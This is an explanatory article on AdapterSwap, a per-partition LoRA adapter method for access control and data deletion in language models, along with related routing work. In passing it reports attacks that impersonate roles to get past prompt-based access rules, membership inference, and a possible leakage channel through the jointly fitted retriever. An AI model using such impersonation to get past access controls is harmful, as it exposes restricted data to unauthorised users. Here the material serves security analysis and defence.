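# AdapterSwap: Fleshman and Van Durme's method for access control and data removal in language models

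## How AdapterSwap divides knowledge among adapters

A large language model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. An organisation can teach a model its own documents by continuing the training on them, which is called fine-tuning. In ordinary fine-tuning, every document changes the same weights, so nobody can tell afterwards which weights hold which document. AdapterSwap is a fine-tuning method that trains a separate, small, removable set of weights on each group of documents and leaves the original model, called the base model, unchanged.

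Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) illustrate the purpose of AdapterSwap with a hypothetical hospital. A cardiologist and a member of the finance office both ask how much the average cardiac visit costs. The cardiologist is allowed to read appointment notes and patient records, so the system answers with weights trained on those, and the answer can draw on what cardiac patients paid. The finance officer is allowed to see payroll and supply spending instead, so the system answers from the hospital's own costs, without using the weights trained on patient records.

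William Fleshman, Aleem Khan, Marc Marone and Benjamin Van Durme of Johns Hopkins University posted the paper in April 2024. It appeared that October at CAMLIS, a conference on applied machine learning for information security in Arlington, Virginia. The proceedings version lists only Fleshman and Van Durme but reports the same experiments and numbers.

The paper sets out to meet three needs: access rules that survive training, data deletion, and the ability to keep adding new data. European data protection law lets people withdraw their data from companies, and a court may order a developer to remove copyrighted text. Programmers can opt out of future versions of The Stack, a public collection of source code, but this doesn't affect models already trained on an earlier version. Adding data is difficult because a network that trains on new material tends to lose the old, an effect called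 catastrophic forgetting.

### Low-rank adapters and their size

The removable weights come from LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). Most of a language model consists of large matrices. A layer takes in a vector x and multiplies it by a matrix W with d rows and k columns, and full fine-tuning would change all d × k entries. LoRA freezes W and adds a correction to its output:

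h = Wx + (α/r) · BAx

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k, and α is a constant that scales the correction. Training changes only A and B, which together hold r × (d + k) numbers. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and the model initially behaves the same as the base model. A LoRA adapter, or simply an adapter, consists of one pair of A and B for each matrix it modifies.

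To exchange one adapter for another, the software subtracts BA, which leaves the frozen W, and adds a different product B′A′. Storing many versions of one model therefore takes little space. Hu and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters (weights). At rank 4, on two attention matrices per layer, an adapter took 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for the full model. A hundred versions would therefore fit in about 354 gigabytes, while separate copies would need 35 terabytes.

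AdapterSwap's adapters are far heavier than that. For their main experiments Fleshman and colleagues used rank 64 with α = 128 on all linear layers. The size of such an adapter is easy to work out for Llama-2-7B, one of their four base models. Each of its layers has seven matrices to adapt, which Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, list as four in the attention part and three in the feed-forward part. Hugging Face, the company whose software library the Johns Hopkins team used, gives the dimensions for a Llama model of this size: 4,096 for the hidden representation, 11,008 for the feed-forward part, and 32 layers. So:

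- attention: 4 × 64 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 2,097,152 per layer
- feed-forward: 3 × 64 × (4,096 + 11,008) = 2,899,968 per layer
- all 32 layers: 32 × 4,997,120 = 159,907,840

Each adapter has about 160 million parameters, or 2.4% of a model with 6.74 billion. The same formula gives 2.10 million parameters at rank 4 with two attention matrices per layer, matching the figure in *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025).

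Fleshman and colleagues give a different number, writing that a deletion requires retraining "less than 0.1% of the base model's parameters in our experiments". That figure is too low for Llama-2-7B by a factor of more than twenty. An adapter on all linear layers would need a rank of 2 or less to fit under 0.1%. The smaller adapters they used for news articles, with rank 32 on the attention layers only, would still be about 0.5% of Llama-2-7B.

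The error doesn't undermine the method's logic, since the compute needed for retraining depends more on the amount of data than on the size of the adapter, but it does matter for storage. The main experiments use 21 adapters, which at this size total 3.36 billion parameters, half as many as the base model. An organisation with hundreds of groups of documents would have to store adapters totalling several times the size of the base model.

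### The algorithm, step by step

AdapterSwap first groups documents by their access rules. If a group is too big to retrain an adapter on comfortably, the operator splits it into smaller ones. Each resulting group is called a partition and gets exactly one adapter. Each adapter is fine-tuned only on its own partition, so anyone allowed to read the partition's documents can also be allowed to use its adapter.

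In the experiments, Fleshman and colleagues train each adapter on a single graphics processor for ten passes over its partition, though an operator could train many adapters in parallel. All the adapters start from the same random numbers. This shared start matters when an operator wants to average several adapters into one, but not when using one at a time. Chronopoulou, Peters and colleagues (2023) had found in *AdapterSoup* that averages of adapters with different random starts performed poorly, and Fleshman and colleagues confirm that a common start is critical for mixing.

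With the adapters ready, the system needs a way to choose among them. This is the job of the retriever, a separate and much smaller model, which the operator builds in three moves:

1. Take a random sample of held-out documents from each partition and run them through SBERT, a network that turns a piece of text into a vector of 768 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings land close together.
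2. Shrink these vectors with linear discriminant analysis (LDA). The technique knows which partition each sample came from. It looks for the directions along which samples from different partitions lie far apart while samples from the same partition stay close. With 21 partitions, it can produce at most 20 such directions.
3. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the shrunken vectors. This describes the samples as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds, with as many clouds as there are adapters.

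A query then goes through the same embedding and the same projection, which gives a point z. The retriever ranks the adapters by the density of their clouds at z. Next the system strikes out every adapter the user has no right to, and applies the highest-ranked one that remains. In symbols, with P(u) for the set of adapters that user u may use and p_k(z) for the density of cloud k at the query's point:

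k* = argmax p_k(z), over all k in P(u)

The finance officer's question may well be closest to the patient records. The adapter for those records is not in P(u), so the system moves to the next adapter on the list. Fleshman and colleagues also tried averaging the best two or three adapters, but in their tests this did worse than using the single best one.

Because each partition has its own adapter, the operator can delete a document by removing it from its partition, discarding that partition's adapter and training a new one on the remaining data. The other adapters don't change. Adding new data is, in principle, just as simple. The operator creates a new partition, trains its adapter and refits the retriever, which takes little compute.

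Much of this comes from AdapterSoup, as Fleshman and colleagues acknowledge. Chronopoulou and colleagues had already trained one adapter per website on the same 21 sites and chosen among them with a Gaussian mixture of 21 components. Their adapters were small extra layers inside GPT-2, not LoRA matrices. Their goal was instead to help a model handle websites it had never seen, so they averaged the adapters of up to five related sites. This worked modestly well, and over ten unfamiliar sites the average perplexity (an error measure, lower is better) was 27.6 for plain GPT-2, 24.0 with one well-chosen adapter and 23.1 with an average of several.

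Fleshman and colleagues' main contribution is a new use for the separation. Chronopoulou and colleagues kept websites apart in order to recombine them, whereas AdapterSwap keeps partitions apart so that the operator can control access to each one and limit the disruption from deleting data. Its smaller, technical additions are using LoRA, using LDA instead of an older projection method that ignores the partition labels, and choosing an adapter anew for each query.

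### Data, models and the measure of success

The main test data are 1,064,304 documents from 21 websites in C4, a large public collection of cleaned web pages. The sites include booking.com, the *Daily Mail*, *Wired*, a forum for Apple users and several publishers of scientific journals. They range in size from 10,630 documents (the PLOS journals) to 85,647 (Eventbrite). Each website serves as one access category. For the experiment on forgetting, the team used 2020 English news articles from the News Crawl collection, partitioned by month.

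The base models were Falcon-7B, Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, open models of roughly seven billion parameters from 2023 and early 2024. They are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The method doesn't depend on any feature specific to them, but the results might differ with other models.

Every experiment uses the same task. The researchers cut a document in half, give the model the first half, and record the probability it assigns to each token (a word or a piece of one) that really follows in the second. From these probabilities they compute the perplexity. For a second half of N tokens it is

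perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(token i | everything before it) )

which is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1. Llama-2-7B scored 1.8 with the right adapter, meaning the one trained on the document in question (the paper calls it the oracle adapter). That corresponds to an average probability of about 0.56 per token. After the team had purged the documents and retrained the adapter, the score was 11.9, or about 0.08 per token.

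A perplexity of 1.8 is extraordinarily low for ordinary web text. The adapter was trained on these same documents ten times, so the score measures how well the model has memorised them. Fleshman and colleagues chose the task to measure memorisation, and it suits the question of whether the model retains anything from a document. It is weaker evidence for the hospital example, because the cardiologist wants an answer assembled from many records, not the second half of one record recited. No experiment in the paper tests question answering, which Fleshman and colleagues leave to future work.

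Smaller partitions tended to give better perplexities in the AdapterSwap experiments. Fleshman and colleagues think the likely cause is that an adapter on a small partition has more parameters for each token of training text. There is some doubt about this because they compared different websites, and splitting one website into pieces of different sizes would have been a cleaner test. They also measured size in documents rather than tokens. PLOS has the fewest documents of all 21 sites, but it has the most text in Chronopoulou and colleagues' count of the same sites, at 53 million training tokens, because journal articles are much longer than pages such as event listings. Having fewer tokens may therefore have had little to do with the better perplexities. An operator who splits a large partition can expect quicker retraining, but nobody has properly measured whether quality also improves.

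### New months without forgetting the old

The forgetting experiment compares three ways of keeping a model up to date with the news. Fleshman and colleagues ran it only on Falcon-7B because the alternatives to AdapterSwap required a lot of compute. Sequential fine-tuning continues training on each new month of articles. Full retraining starts again from the base model each month and trains one adapter on all the months so far. AdapterSwap trains a separate adapter for each month. After each new month, the team measured perplexity on the first month's articles.

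Sequential fine-tuning got worse quickly. Full retraining did better but also got worse as more months were added, which Fleshman and colleagues attributed to the fixed capacity of a single adapter. AdapterSwap's performance stayed steady. The paper shows these results only in a chart, on a scale from about 10 to 14, so the differences are only a few points. The scores are also far from the 2.9 that Falcon reached on the websites with the right adapter. These lighter news adapters seem to have memorised much less to begin with.

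The flat line was nearly inevitable. The base model is frozen and the first month's adapter doesn't change after training, so the same documents must get the same score however many months follow. The team also applied that adapter by hand for every measurement, which excluded retriever errors. In real use, the retriever would have to find the adapter among a growing number of others, and a news story from March reads much like one from April. Even on the websites, which should be easier to tell apart, it ranked the right adapter first only 69% to 81% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that old knowledge stays stored, but it doesn't measure how often a user would get it back.

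The comparison with full retraining is also a little unfair. By the end of the year, AdapterSwap has twelve adapters, one per month, while the retrained model has a single adapter of the same rank. A larger adapter would probably have improved the retrained model. Biderman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on programming exercises and tested it on a standard set of 164 problems. After four passes over the data, it solved 36% of them with a rank-16 adapter, 42% with rank 64, and 50% with rank 256, which matched the best result from full fine-tuning. A retrained adapter with twelve times the rank would have been a fairer comparison, but nobody knows how much of the gap it would have closed.

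The experiment doesn't measure another kind of forgetting, the loss of the base model's general abilities while an adapter is in place. LoRA tends to cause less of this loss than full fine-tuning. When Biderman and colleagues trained on 20 billion tokens of code, the average score on three tests of common sense and school science ended at 0.545 with full fine-tuning and 0.617 with a rank-256 adapter. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) still reports a substantial drop in earlier abilities under standard LoRA, and an added penalty on harmful changes prevented roughly four percentage points of that drop. In AdapterSoup, an adapter trained on booking.com raised GPT-2's perplexity on Yelp reviews from 36.2 to 49.4, so the model predicted those reviews better without the adapter.

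Removing an adapter in AdapterSwap restores the base model intact, which ordinary fine-tuning does not allow. This does not protect general ability during a query, when the user gets the base model plus whichever adapter the retriever picked. Fleshman and colleagues did not test general ability in that state.

Keeping every adapter forever also means that the collection grows with each batch of data. *Route, Reuse, Repurpose*, a more recent paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes a system that limits this growth. The system sends each input to the nearest adapter and creates a new one when the input looks unfamiliar. Once the pool is full, it overwrites the least-used adapter. This deliberately allows some forgetting, which might be acceptable for a news archive but probably not for a hospital.

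## What the access-control guarantee covers

An organisation can control access to a language model's knowledge in several ways. It can train one model on everything and teach it to refuse requests for information the user may not see. It can keep sensitive documents out of training and have software add only the documents a user may read to the prompt. Or it can put sensitive knowledge into separate weights and load them only for authorised users, as AdapterSwap does.

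A model trained to refuse still holds the restricted knowledge in its weights, so its security depends on how often it refuses correctly. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) reports the accuracy of such models, and those that write answers scored about 5 to 10 percentage points lower than those that only classify a request as allowed or not. Rules written into the prompt are weaker still. In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had attackers impersonate other roles, and 28% to 31% of the attacks got past such rules. AdapterSwap withholds the weights instead, so a prompt can't extract the contents of an adapter that isn't loaded.

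Some systems mix these approaches. In *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing*, Shaaban and Elmahallawy (2026) train a separate adapter for each disclosure policy, such as full access or masked personal details. A request with the right secret token reaches the private knowledge, and other requests get an answer with the personal data removed or hidden.

### What the AdapterSwap test measured

To test access control, Fleshman and colleagues had the retriever pick the best adapter for every document twice, once from all 21 and once from the 20 left after removing the right adapter. The perplexities were:

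| Base model | With access | Without access |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 4.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.1 | 68.0 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4 | 15.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9 | 28.2 |

Losing access multiplied perplexity by about 4 for Falcon and 22 for Gemma. Some increase is unsurprising, since the remaining adapters had never trained on the restricted site. The size of the increase mostly reflects how thoroughly the site's own adapter had memorised its pages.

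The test leaves out the base model with no adapter, which is the comparison needed to look for a leak. If Llama-2 alone scored 15 on these documents, a score of 15.2 without access would suggest that the other adapters revealed nothing about them. If it scored 25 alone, the other adapters must have helped, either because they had learned web English in general or because they held some of the same text. An unsuitable adapter can also make predictions worse, so Gemma's 68.0 may reflect damage from the wrong adapter more than protection.

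The team also did not try to extract restricted text. Perplexity is an average over many tokens, so it could stay high even if the model reproduced one phone number exactly. If the right adapter is absent, the number would have to come from another source, such as the base model's pretraining or a copy of the document in another partition. This limits the guarantee, because AdapterSwap controls access to whole partitions rather than individual facts. If an invoice in the finance partition names a patient's diagnosis, the finance adapter may learn the diagnosis.

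### Non-interference

Computer security has a strict definition of what an organisation would want here, called non-interference. Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, adapted it to machine learning. They divide the training data D into security domains d_1, …, d_m, which correspond to AdapterSwap's partitions. A user's access policy a is the set of domains that the user may read. Two datasets D and D′ are equivalent for this user, written D =_a D′, if d_j = d′_j for every j in a. Let M_D(a, x) be the probability distribution over outputs when a model trained on D answers query x under policy a. The model satisfies non-interference for a if

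for all D, D′ and x: D =_a D′ ⇒ M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x)

If someone rewrites every document the user may not read and then rebuilds the whole system, the user must still get the same outputs with the same probabilities. The rule is broken if the outputs reveal even a hint that the restricted documents have changed.

For a system built from separate modules, Tiwari and colleagues set three requirements:

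- **Parameter isolation:** each domain's data affects only its own module.
- **Secure gating:** the choice of modules uses no information from domains the user may not read.
- **Secure aggregation:** the same holds for the way the system combines the chosen modules.

Many modular models learn their gate from the whole training set, so even if an operator blocks the restricted modules, the gate's choice among the permitted ones may still depend on restricted data.

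Tiwari and colleagues avoid this by computing a vector for each domain from that domain's text alone, using a public pretrained network. Their system compares the query only with the vectors of permitted domains. They tested it with GPT-2 on 50 Reddit forums under 500 randomly chosen access policies. Compared with plain GPT-2, perplexity fell by 11.5% on average when the user could read one forum and by about 38% when the user could read all 50. Ordinary fine-tuning on everything, which has no access control, reduced it by 48%. On 79 code repositories, the reductions were 44% to 62% with full access, compared with roughly 75% for ordinary fine-tuning. Isolation therefore loses some of the benefit of training on private data but keeps most of it.

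However, one of Fleshman and Van Durme's faster gates does not seem to meet the definition. It sorts all the domains into clusters in advance, then searches only the cluster nearest to the query. The system recomputes each cluster's centre from the permitted domains, but it used every domain to form the clusters. A change to a restricted domain could therefore put two permitted domains in different clusters and change which of them the search considers.

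### The retriever as a possible channel

AdapterSwap meets the requirement of parameter isolation because training on new patient records can't change any of the payroll adapter's parameters. Aggregation is also not a problem when the system applies only one adapter.

The design falls short in the retriever. The operator fits the retriever's projection and Gaussian mixture on samples from every partition, and the system removes forbidden adapters only after ranking them. A restricted partition can therefore affect the order of the permitted adapters.

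As an invented example, suppose document embeddings have only two coordinates and the projection keeps one direction. Partitions A, B and C form round clouds of equal size and width, centred at (0, 0) for A, (2, 2) for B and (4, 0) for C. A user with access to A and B, but not C, sends a query whose embedding is (0.5, 1.5).

The three centres differ most along the horizontal axis, so the projection keeps the horizontal coordinate. The query is 0.5 from A and 1.5 from B on that axis, so the retriever picks A. Someone then replaces C's documents, which moves C's centre to (0, 4), and the operator refits the retriever. The centres now differ most along the vertical axis, where the query is 1.5 from A and 0.5 from B, so the retriever picks B. The answer comes from a different adapter even though the user's rights, the query and the documents in A and B have not changed.

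Keeping only one direction exaggerates the effect. With both directions, moving C's centre would not reverse this particular ranking. But the real retriever also discards most directions, and samples from all partitions influence which ones it keeps. C can also affect the scores of A and B because the clouds are fitted jointly.

This is interference by the strict definition, though nobody has demonstrated a leak through it. To exploit it, a user would have to notice which adapter had answered and compare answers from before and after a refit. Many carefully chosen queries might reveal something about C's topics, but recovering a sentence from C this way looks far harder.

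Scoring each partition using only its own samples would close the channel but would probably reduce accuracy. Fleshman and Van Durme wrote in 2025 that trained routers raise security concerns, and in later work they look for ways to choose adapters without using training data.

### How differential privacy differs

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn from any one person's data. Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, state it for two datasets D and D′ that differ in the data of a single user. For every set S of possible outputs,

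Pr[f(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[f(D′) ∈ S] + δ

ε and δ set the permitted leakage. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, one person's data can change the probability of an output by a factor of at most about 2.7. At ε = 8, the maximum factor is nearly 3,000.

Differential privacy's limit applies to everyone, so it would also stop the cardiologist from learning about a particular patient's visit. Non-interference lets the cardiologist learn everything in the permitted records while preventing the finance officer from learning anything from them. Differential privacy also weakens when many records contain related information. Tiwari and colleagues point out that protecting a whole group multiplies ε by the group's size, and their Reddit domains held between 3,000 and 900,000 samples. However, they recommend differential privacy for a service with millions of users who each have private data, because training an adapter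 for every person would cost too much.

### Later adapter designs

*AC-LoRA* (Lazier, Dhar and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) describes a similar system that stores each adapter together with embeddings of the documents it was trained on. The system finds the permitted adapters whose documents best match the query and weights their outputs by similarity, without training a router. On two datasets it matched or beat the leading methods for mixing LoRA adapters. This design avoids AdapterSwap's jointly fitted projection, but the notes with Huawei's code describe a feature that conflicts with non-interference. When the most relevant adapter is off limits, the system hints to the user that better information may exist. The hint helps a user who can ask for permission, but it also suggests to an employee asking about a rumoured merger that the company holds restricted information about it.

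Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) compared three arrangements in *Permissioned LLMs*, presented at the same conference. Activate trains one adapter per domain and switches on the relevant one, much as AdapterSwap does. Merge combines the adapters for several permitted domains. Union trains an adapter on the combined data of several domains, so it needs more training as the number of useful combinations grows.

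Their correctness condition is weaker than non-interference. It requires the model to answer using only weights that the user's domains have affected, plus weights that no domain has affected. AdapterSwap would meet this condition because it does not cover how a separate retriever chooses those weights.

Jayaraman and colleagues also propose measuring "access advantage", the difference between a model's performance on domains the user may access and on those the user may not. One version compares usefulness, and another uses membership inference, an attack that guesses from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. After testing these measures on five public datasets, they concluded that the measures can show whether a system keeps its domains apart. AdapterSwap's perplexity gap is an informal version of the same kind of evidence. A large gap shows that access makes a difference,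 but it does not quite prove that a user without access learns nothing.

Jayaraman and colleagues treat a high score on the membership measure as good, because it means that the domains are well separated. Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) interpret it the opposite way in *PermDoRA*. Their system adds domain adapters to a shared baseline adapter and merges the permitted ones. On three subject areas of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it scored 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect distinction. They took this as a sign that the design does not guarantee privacy. A direct leakage test would switch off the restricted adapter and check whether the attack then does no better than chance.

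PermDoRA's results warrant some caution. The domain adapters raised SimpleQA accuracy by 11.8 percentage points in the security audit but by only 1.1 points in the main comparison, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. A more consistent finding is that two ways of averaging adapters performed almost identically. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues describe the system as a way to combine modules and explicitly don't claim strict isolation.

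### Whether knowledge separates cleanly

Zhang and colleagues object to dividing knowledge among weights. They argue that a language model spreads its knowledge throughout the network and mixes restricted facts with general abilities, so a clean separation would damage the model. They don't test this claim, and their experiments include no adapter system for comparison.

The entanglement argument is a strong objection to removing patient records from a model that has already learned them along with everything else. AdapterSwap instead keeps the records out of the shared weights from the start, so the restricted partition has not contributed to the base model's knowledge, however entangled that knowledge is. What the base model already knew from pretraining is a separate problem. Entanglement could still make a separately trained adapter less useful, and the gap between 38% and 48% in Tiwari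 and colleagues' Reddit test gives some idea of how much.

Zhang and colleagues also say that role-specific adapters require more resources as roles multiply. This is partly right, because AdapterSwap needs an adapter for every distinct set of access rules among the documents, and there can be many such sets. But a new role that combines existing permissions needs no new training.

Their alternative changes the model's internal activations while it answers, pushing them towards a pattern typical of the user's department and away from those of other departments. It needs no fine-tuning and cut the success rate of attacks from about 90% to 8–10%. An attacker who can keep trying would probably still get through.

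### Filtering documents instead

The harder objection for AdapterSwap is that an organisation may not need to train on its restricted documents at all. Wutschitz and colleagues write the alternative as

f(x, D, U) = g(x, D_U)

where g is a model trained on public data, x is the query, and D_U contains only the documents that every user in the group U may read. Restricted documents never enter the calculation, so non-interference follows immediately. The search component must meet the same condition. A search engine that weights words by their frequency across all documents, including restricted ones, would reopen a channel like the one in AdapterSwap's retriever.

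Wutschitz and colleagues compared this approach with fine-tuning on scientific articles, treating each author as a user with access to their own papers. The model was GPT-3, and it had to predict the rest of an abstract from its beginning. On 50 abstracts, with the first quarter given, the perplexities were:

| Method | Journal articles | Preprints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 alone | 10.2 | 11.8 |
| Fine-tuned on the authors' papers | 8.39 | 10.3 |
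| Retrieval from the authors' papers | 7.77 | 8.00 |

Retrieval performed best on both collections, but the task favored it because the authors' papers included the body of the article whose abstract the model was predicting. Without that article, retrieval scored 9.50 on the full set of journal articles, compared with 10.5 for GPT-3 alone, so it still helped, but much less.

Fleshman and colleagues give several reasons for preferring adapters to retrieval. A prompt has room for a limited amount of text, while each of their adapters covered more than 50 million tokens on average by their count. Even a million-token prompt would hold only about a fiftieth of that. Models may also overlook material in the middle of a long prompt, and processing retrieved text slows down every answer. But a question about one patient's bill needs only a few relevant pages, so the size of the whole archive hardly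 matters. They also object that retrieval depends on finding the right documents, but AdapterSwap likewise depends on finding the right adapter.

Retrieval also handles changing permissions better. Both systems can revoke a user's access immediately, but when the access rules for a single document change, AdapterSwap has to retrain both the adapter the document leaves and the one it joins. A retrieval system only has to update the document's label. It can also show the user which documents it used. Fleshman and colleagues did not compare the two directly, but suggested that a hybrid might work well. Tiwari and colleagues also expect organisations to need both, and consider fine-tuning better suited to absorbing a writing style, specialist vocabulary or a large body of material. For the hospital's billing question, filtered retrieval looks like the better choice.

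## Choosing the right adapter and combining several

Because AdapterSwap divides knowledge among adapters, it has to find the right adapter for every query. This division also makes it harder to combine knowledge from different adapters. A retrieval system can put passages from two departments into the same prompt, but AdapterSwap would have to combine two sets of weights.

### How often the retriever is right

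Fleshman and colleagues tested the retriever on their 21 websites, where exactly one adapter had trained on each document. The table gives the share of documents for which it ranked the right adapter first, followed by perplexities:

| Base model | Right adapter ranked first | Right adapter | Retriever's first choice | Top two averaged | Top three averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 77% | 2.9 | 4.2 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
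| Gemma-7B | 69% | 1.7 | 3.1 | 588 | 1,456 |
| Llama-2-7B | 81% | 1.8 | 2.4 | 19.5 | 25.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 1.4 | 1.9 | 34.8 | 43.0 |

The right adapter was among the top three choices 93% to 95% of the time. Fleshman and colleagues therefore suggest producing an answer with each of several adapters and using a separate component to choose one answer, though they didn't build this.

The accuracy of adapter selection depends heavily on LDA, the projection that uses the partition labels. With the older method, which ignores the labels, the first choice was right only 45% to 53% of the time. An operator who gives up the jointly fitted LDA projection for strict isolation may therefore lose much of the accuracy.

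### Why averaging does so much damage

The top two adapters included the right one for 82% to 88% of documents, so the average usually combined it with one wrong adapter. For Gemma, Llama-2 and Mistral, averaging gave worse results than the access test, where the right adapter was missing. Falcon did slightly better with the average.

Researchers call this effect interference. Some of it can come from simple arithmetic. If the system averages the A and B matrices of two adapters separately and then multiplies them, the result is

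½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁)

Averaging two adapters' A and B matrices separately, then multiplying the averages, reduces each adapter's own correction to a quarter of its strength. It also adds the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which pair matrices that were never trained together. Averaging the products instead gives ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂), which has no cross terms, but the wrong adapter still adds a correction meant for other text.

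Fleshman and colleagues don't state how they averaged adapters, but the need for a shared random start suggests that they averaged the A and B matrices separately. Reordering the columns of B and the rows of A in the same way leaves the product BA unchanged, so the order affects an average of the separate matrices but not an average of the products. Fleshman and Van Durme (2025) give this explanation in *SpectR* and recommend averaging the products when adapters come from different sources.

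Combining adapters can work in easier cases. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *JevSoup*, averaged the complete products of two adapters on 14 multiple-choice tasks. With the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model, accuracy was 73.2% with one adapter and 74.6% with two. They then removed the part of the second adapter's correction that acts on the same input directions as the first:

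ΔW₂′ = ΔW₂(I − QQᵀ)

Here ΔW₂ is the second adapter's full correction, I is the identity matrix, and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the inputs the first adapter responds to. This raised accuracy to 75.3%. Weakening an adapter probably harms its ability to choose among given answers much less than its ability to recite a memorised document.

Suppose someone at the hospital asks whether spending on supplies rose with the number of cardiac visits. Answering requires supply records and appointment notes, which are in different partitions. Each partition's adapter holds only half the information, and averaging the two adapters may not preserve either half reliably. Training a joint adapter on both partitions would avoid the problem, but deleting a document from either would mean retraining the joint adapter too. Putting passages from both partitions into the prompt looks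 simpler.

### Routing from the weights: Arrow and SpectR

Fleshman and Van Durme's later methods drop the separate retriever and use the adapters' own weights to choose among them. They build on Arrow, which Ostapenko, Su and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs*. AdapterSwap's retriever chooses once per query, but Arrow chooses again for every token at every layer, so one answer could in principle draw on several adapters without averaging them.

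Arrow relies on the singular value decomposition, which rewrites an adapter's product as

BA = USVᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular input directions, the columns of U are the matching output directions, and the diagonal matrix S holds the factors by which the adapter stretches an input along each direction. Arrow keeps only v₁, the input direction with the largest factor. For a token's internal vector x, the adapter's score is the absolute value of v₁ᵀx. The idea is that inputs resembling an adapter's training data should line up with the direction it stretches most.

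An adapter of rank 64 has up to 64 such directions, and SpectR uses all of them where Arrow uses only one. Its original score is ‖Vᵀx‖, the length of the part of x that lies along the adapter's input directions. For an adapter of rank r, this takes r times as many calculations as Arrow, and every adapter has to be in GPU memory.

Fleshman and Van Durme tested SpectR on nine language tasks with four models of roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters. They counted a token as correctly routed if the adapter for its task was among the top four. Random choice would route 44% of tokens correctly. Arrow averaged 48% to 50%, depending on the model, and SpectR averaged 52% to 55%. They hadn't expected near-perfect scores because many tokens occur in every dataset.

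SpectR improved task performance only slightly. Across the four models, it averaged 79.9% to 86.9% of the performance of each task's own adapter, 0.3 to 1.6 points more than averaging all nine adapters without routing. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible sentence endings, Gemma with SpectR reached 30% of the right adapter's accuracy, compared with 38% for Gemma without adapters. Both Arrow and SpectR averaged four adapters in these tests, and Fleshman and Van Durme suspect that the adapters interfered with each other.

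### LAG and the comparison with document retrieval

SpectR requires too much computation for a large library. In *LoRA-Augmented Generation (LAG) for Knowledge-Intensive Language Tasks*, Fleshman and Van Durme (2025) use Arrow to shortlist k adapters, then choose one using a modified SpectR score, ‖SVᵀx‖, which now includes the stretching factors. This score equals ‖BAx‖, the length of the correction the adapter would make, also called its activation norm.

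Fleshman and Van Durme trained one adapter on each of 1,000 Wikipedia articles, adding rewritten versions of each article to provide more training text. They trained five more adapters for tasks such as fact checking and question answering. For each token, LAG chose one knowledge adapter and one task adapter. With k = 20, its second stage examined 20 of the 1,000 knowledge adapters, or 2%.

The test used nine datasets from KILT, a collection of tasks based on Wikipedia. Scores are percentages of the model's performance when the researchers supplied the right knowledge and task adapters by hand. The model without adapters averaged 59.5, Arrow 84.8 and LAG 92.1. Much of LAG's lead came from entity linking (working out which Wikipedia entry a name refers to), where it scored 89.2 against Arrow's 62.6.

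LAG did less well on question answering. It scored 86.0, the same as the model without adapters. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the model answered 27.0% correctly without adapters, 30.9% with LAG and 38.8% with the right adapters, so LAG gave about a third of the improvement that the right adapters did. On TriviaQA, even the right adapters didn't improve the model's score, and LAG lowered it slightly.

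Fleshman and Van Durme also compared LAG with document retrieval, which used BM25, a standard keyword search, to find an article and add it to the prompt. Retrieval alone averaged 72.0, but this comparison is unfair because the model had no task adapters. When both methods used the same task adapters, documents averaged 95.0 and knowledge adapters averaged 92.1, a difference that was not statistically significant.

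The results by task are more useful for choosing a system. Documents did better than adapters on question answering (94.7 against 86.0) and on supplying a missing fact about a named entity (102.7 against 87.5), but worse on entity linking (80.0 against 89.2), where most of the surrounding text may be unrelated to the name.

LAG shows that a knowledge adapter and a task adapter can work together, but not that two bodies of knowledge can. The nine datasets in its test don't include HotpotQA, a KILT dataset whose questions need facts from more than one article.

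### SEQR and its cost

In *SEQR*, Fleshman and Van Durme (2025) explicitly define the goal as finding the adapter with the largest activation norm, ‖BAx‖. They prove that Arrow can miss this adapter, using an example with two adapters, C and D, whose products BA are 2 × 2 matrices. C stretches inputs by 2 along (1, 0) and by 1 along (0, 1). D stretches them by 3 along (1, 1)/√2 and by 1 along (1, −1)/√2. The input is x = (1, 0).

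- Arrow's scores are 1 for C and 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for D, so it picks C.
- The activation norms are 2 for C and √(9/2 + 1/2) = √5 ≈ 2.24 for D, so D responds more strongly.

C's main direction matches the input perfectly, but D stretches its main direction enough to make up for the poorer match. SpectR's original score ties them at 1 because it leaves out the stretching factors, while the version in LAG picks D.

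SEQR finds the largest norm much more cheaply. All adapters share one random A, which stays frozen, and training changes only B. The operator then splits each B into QR, where Q has perpendicular columns of length 1 and R is a small r × r matrix. Multiplying by Q doesn't change a vector's length, so

‖BAx‖ = ‖QRAx‖ = ‖RAx‖

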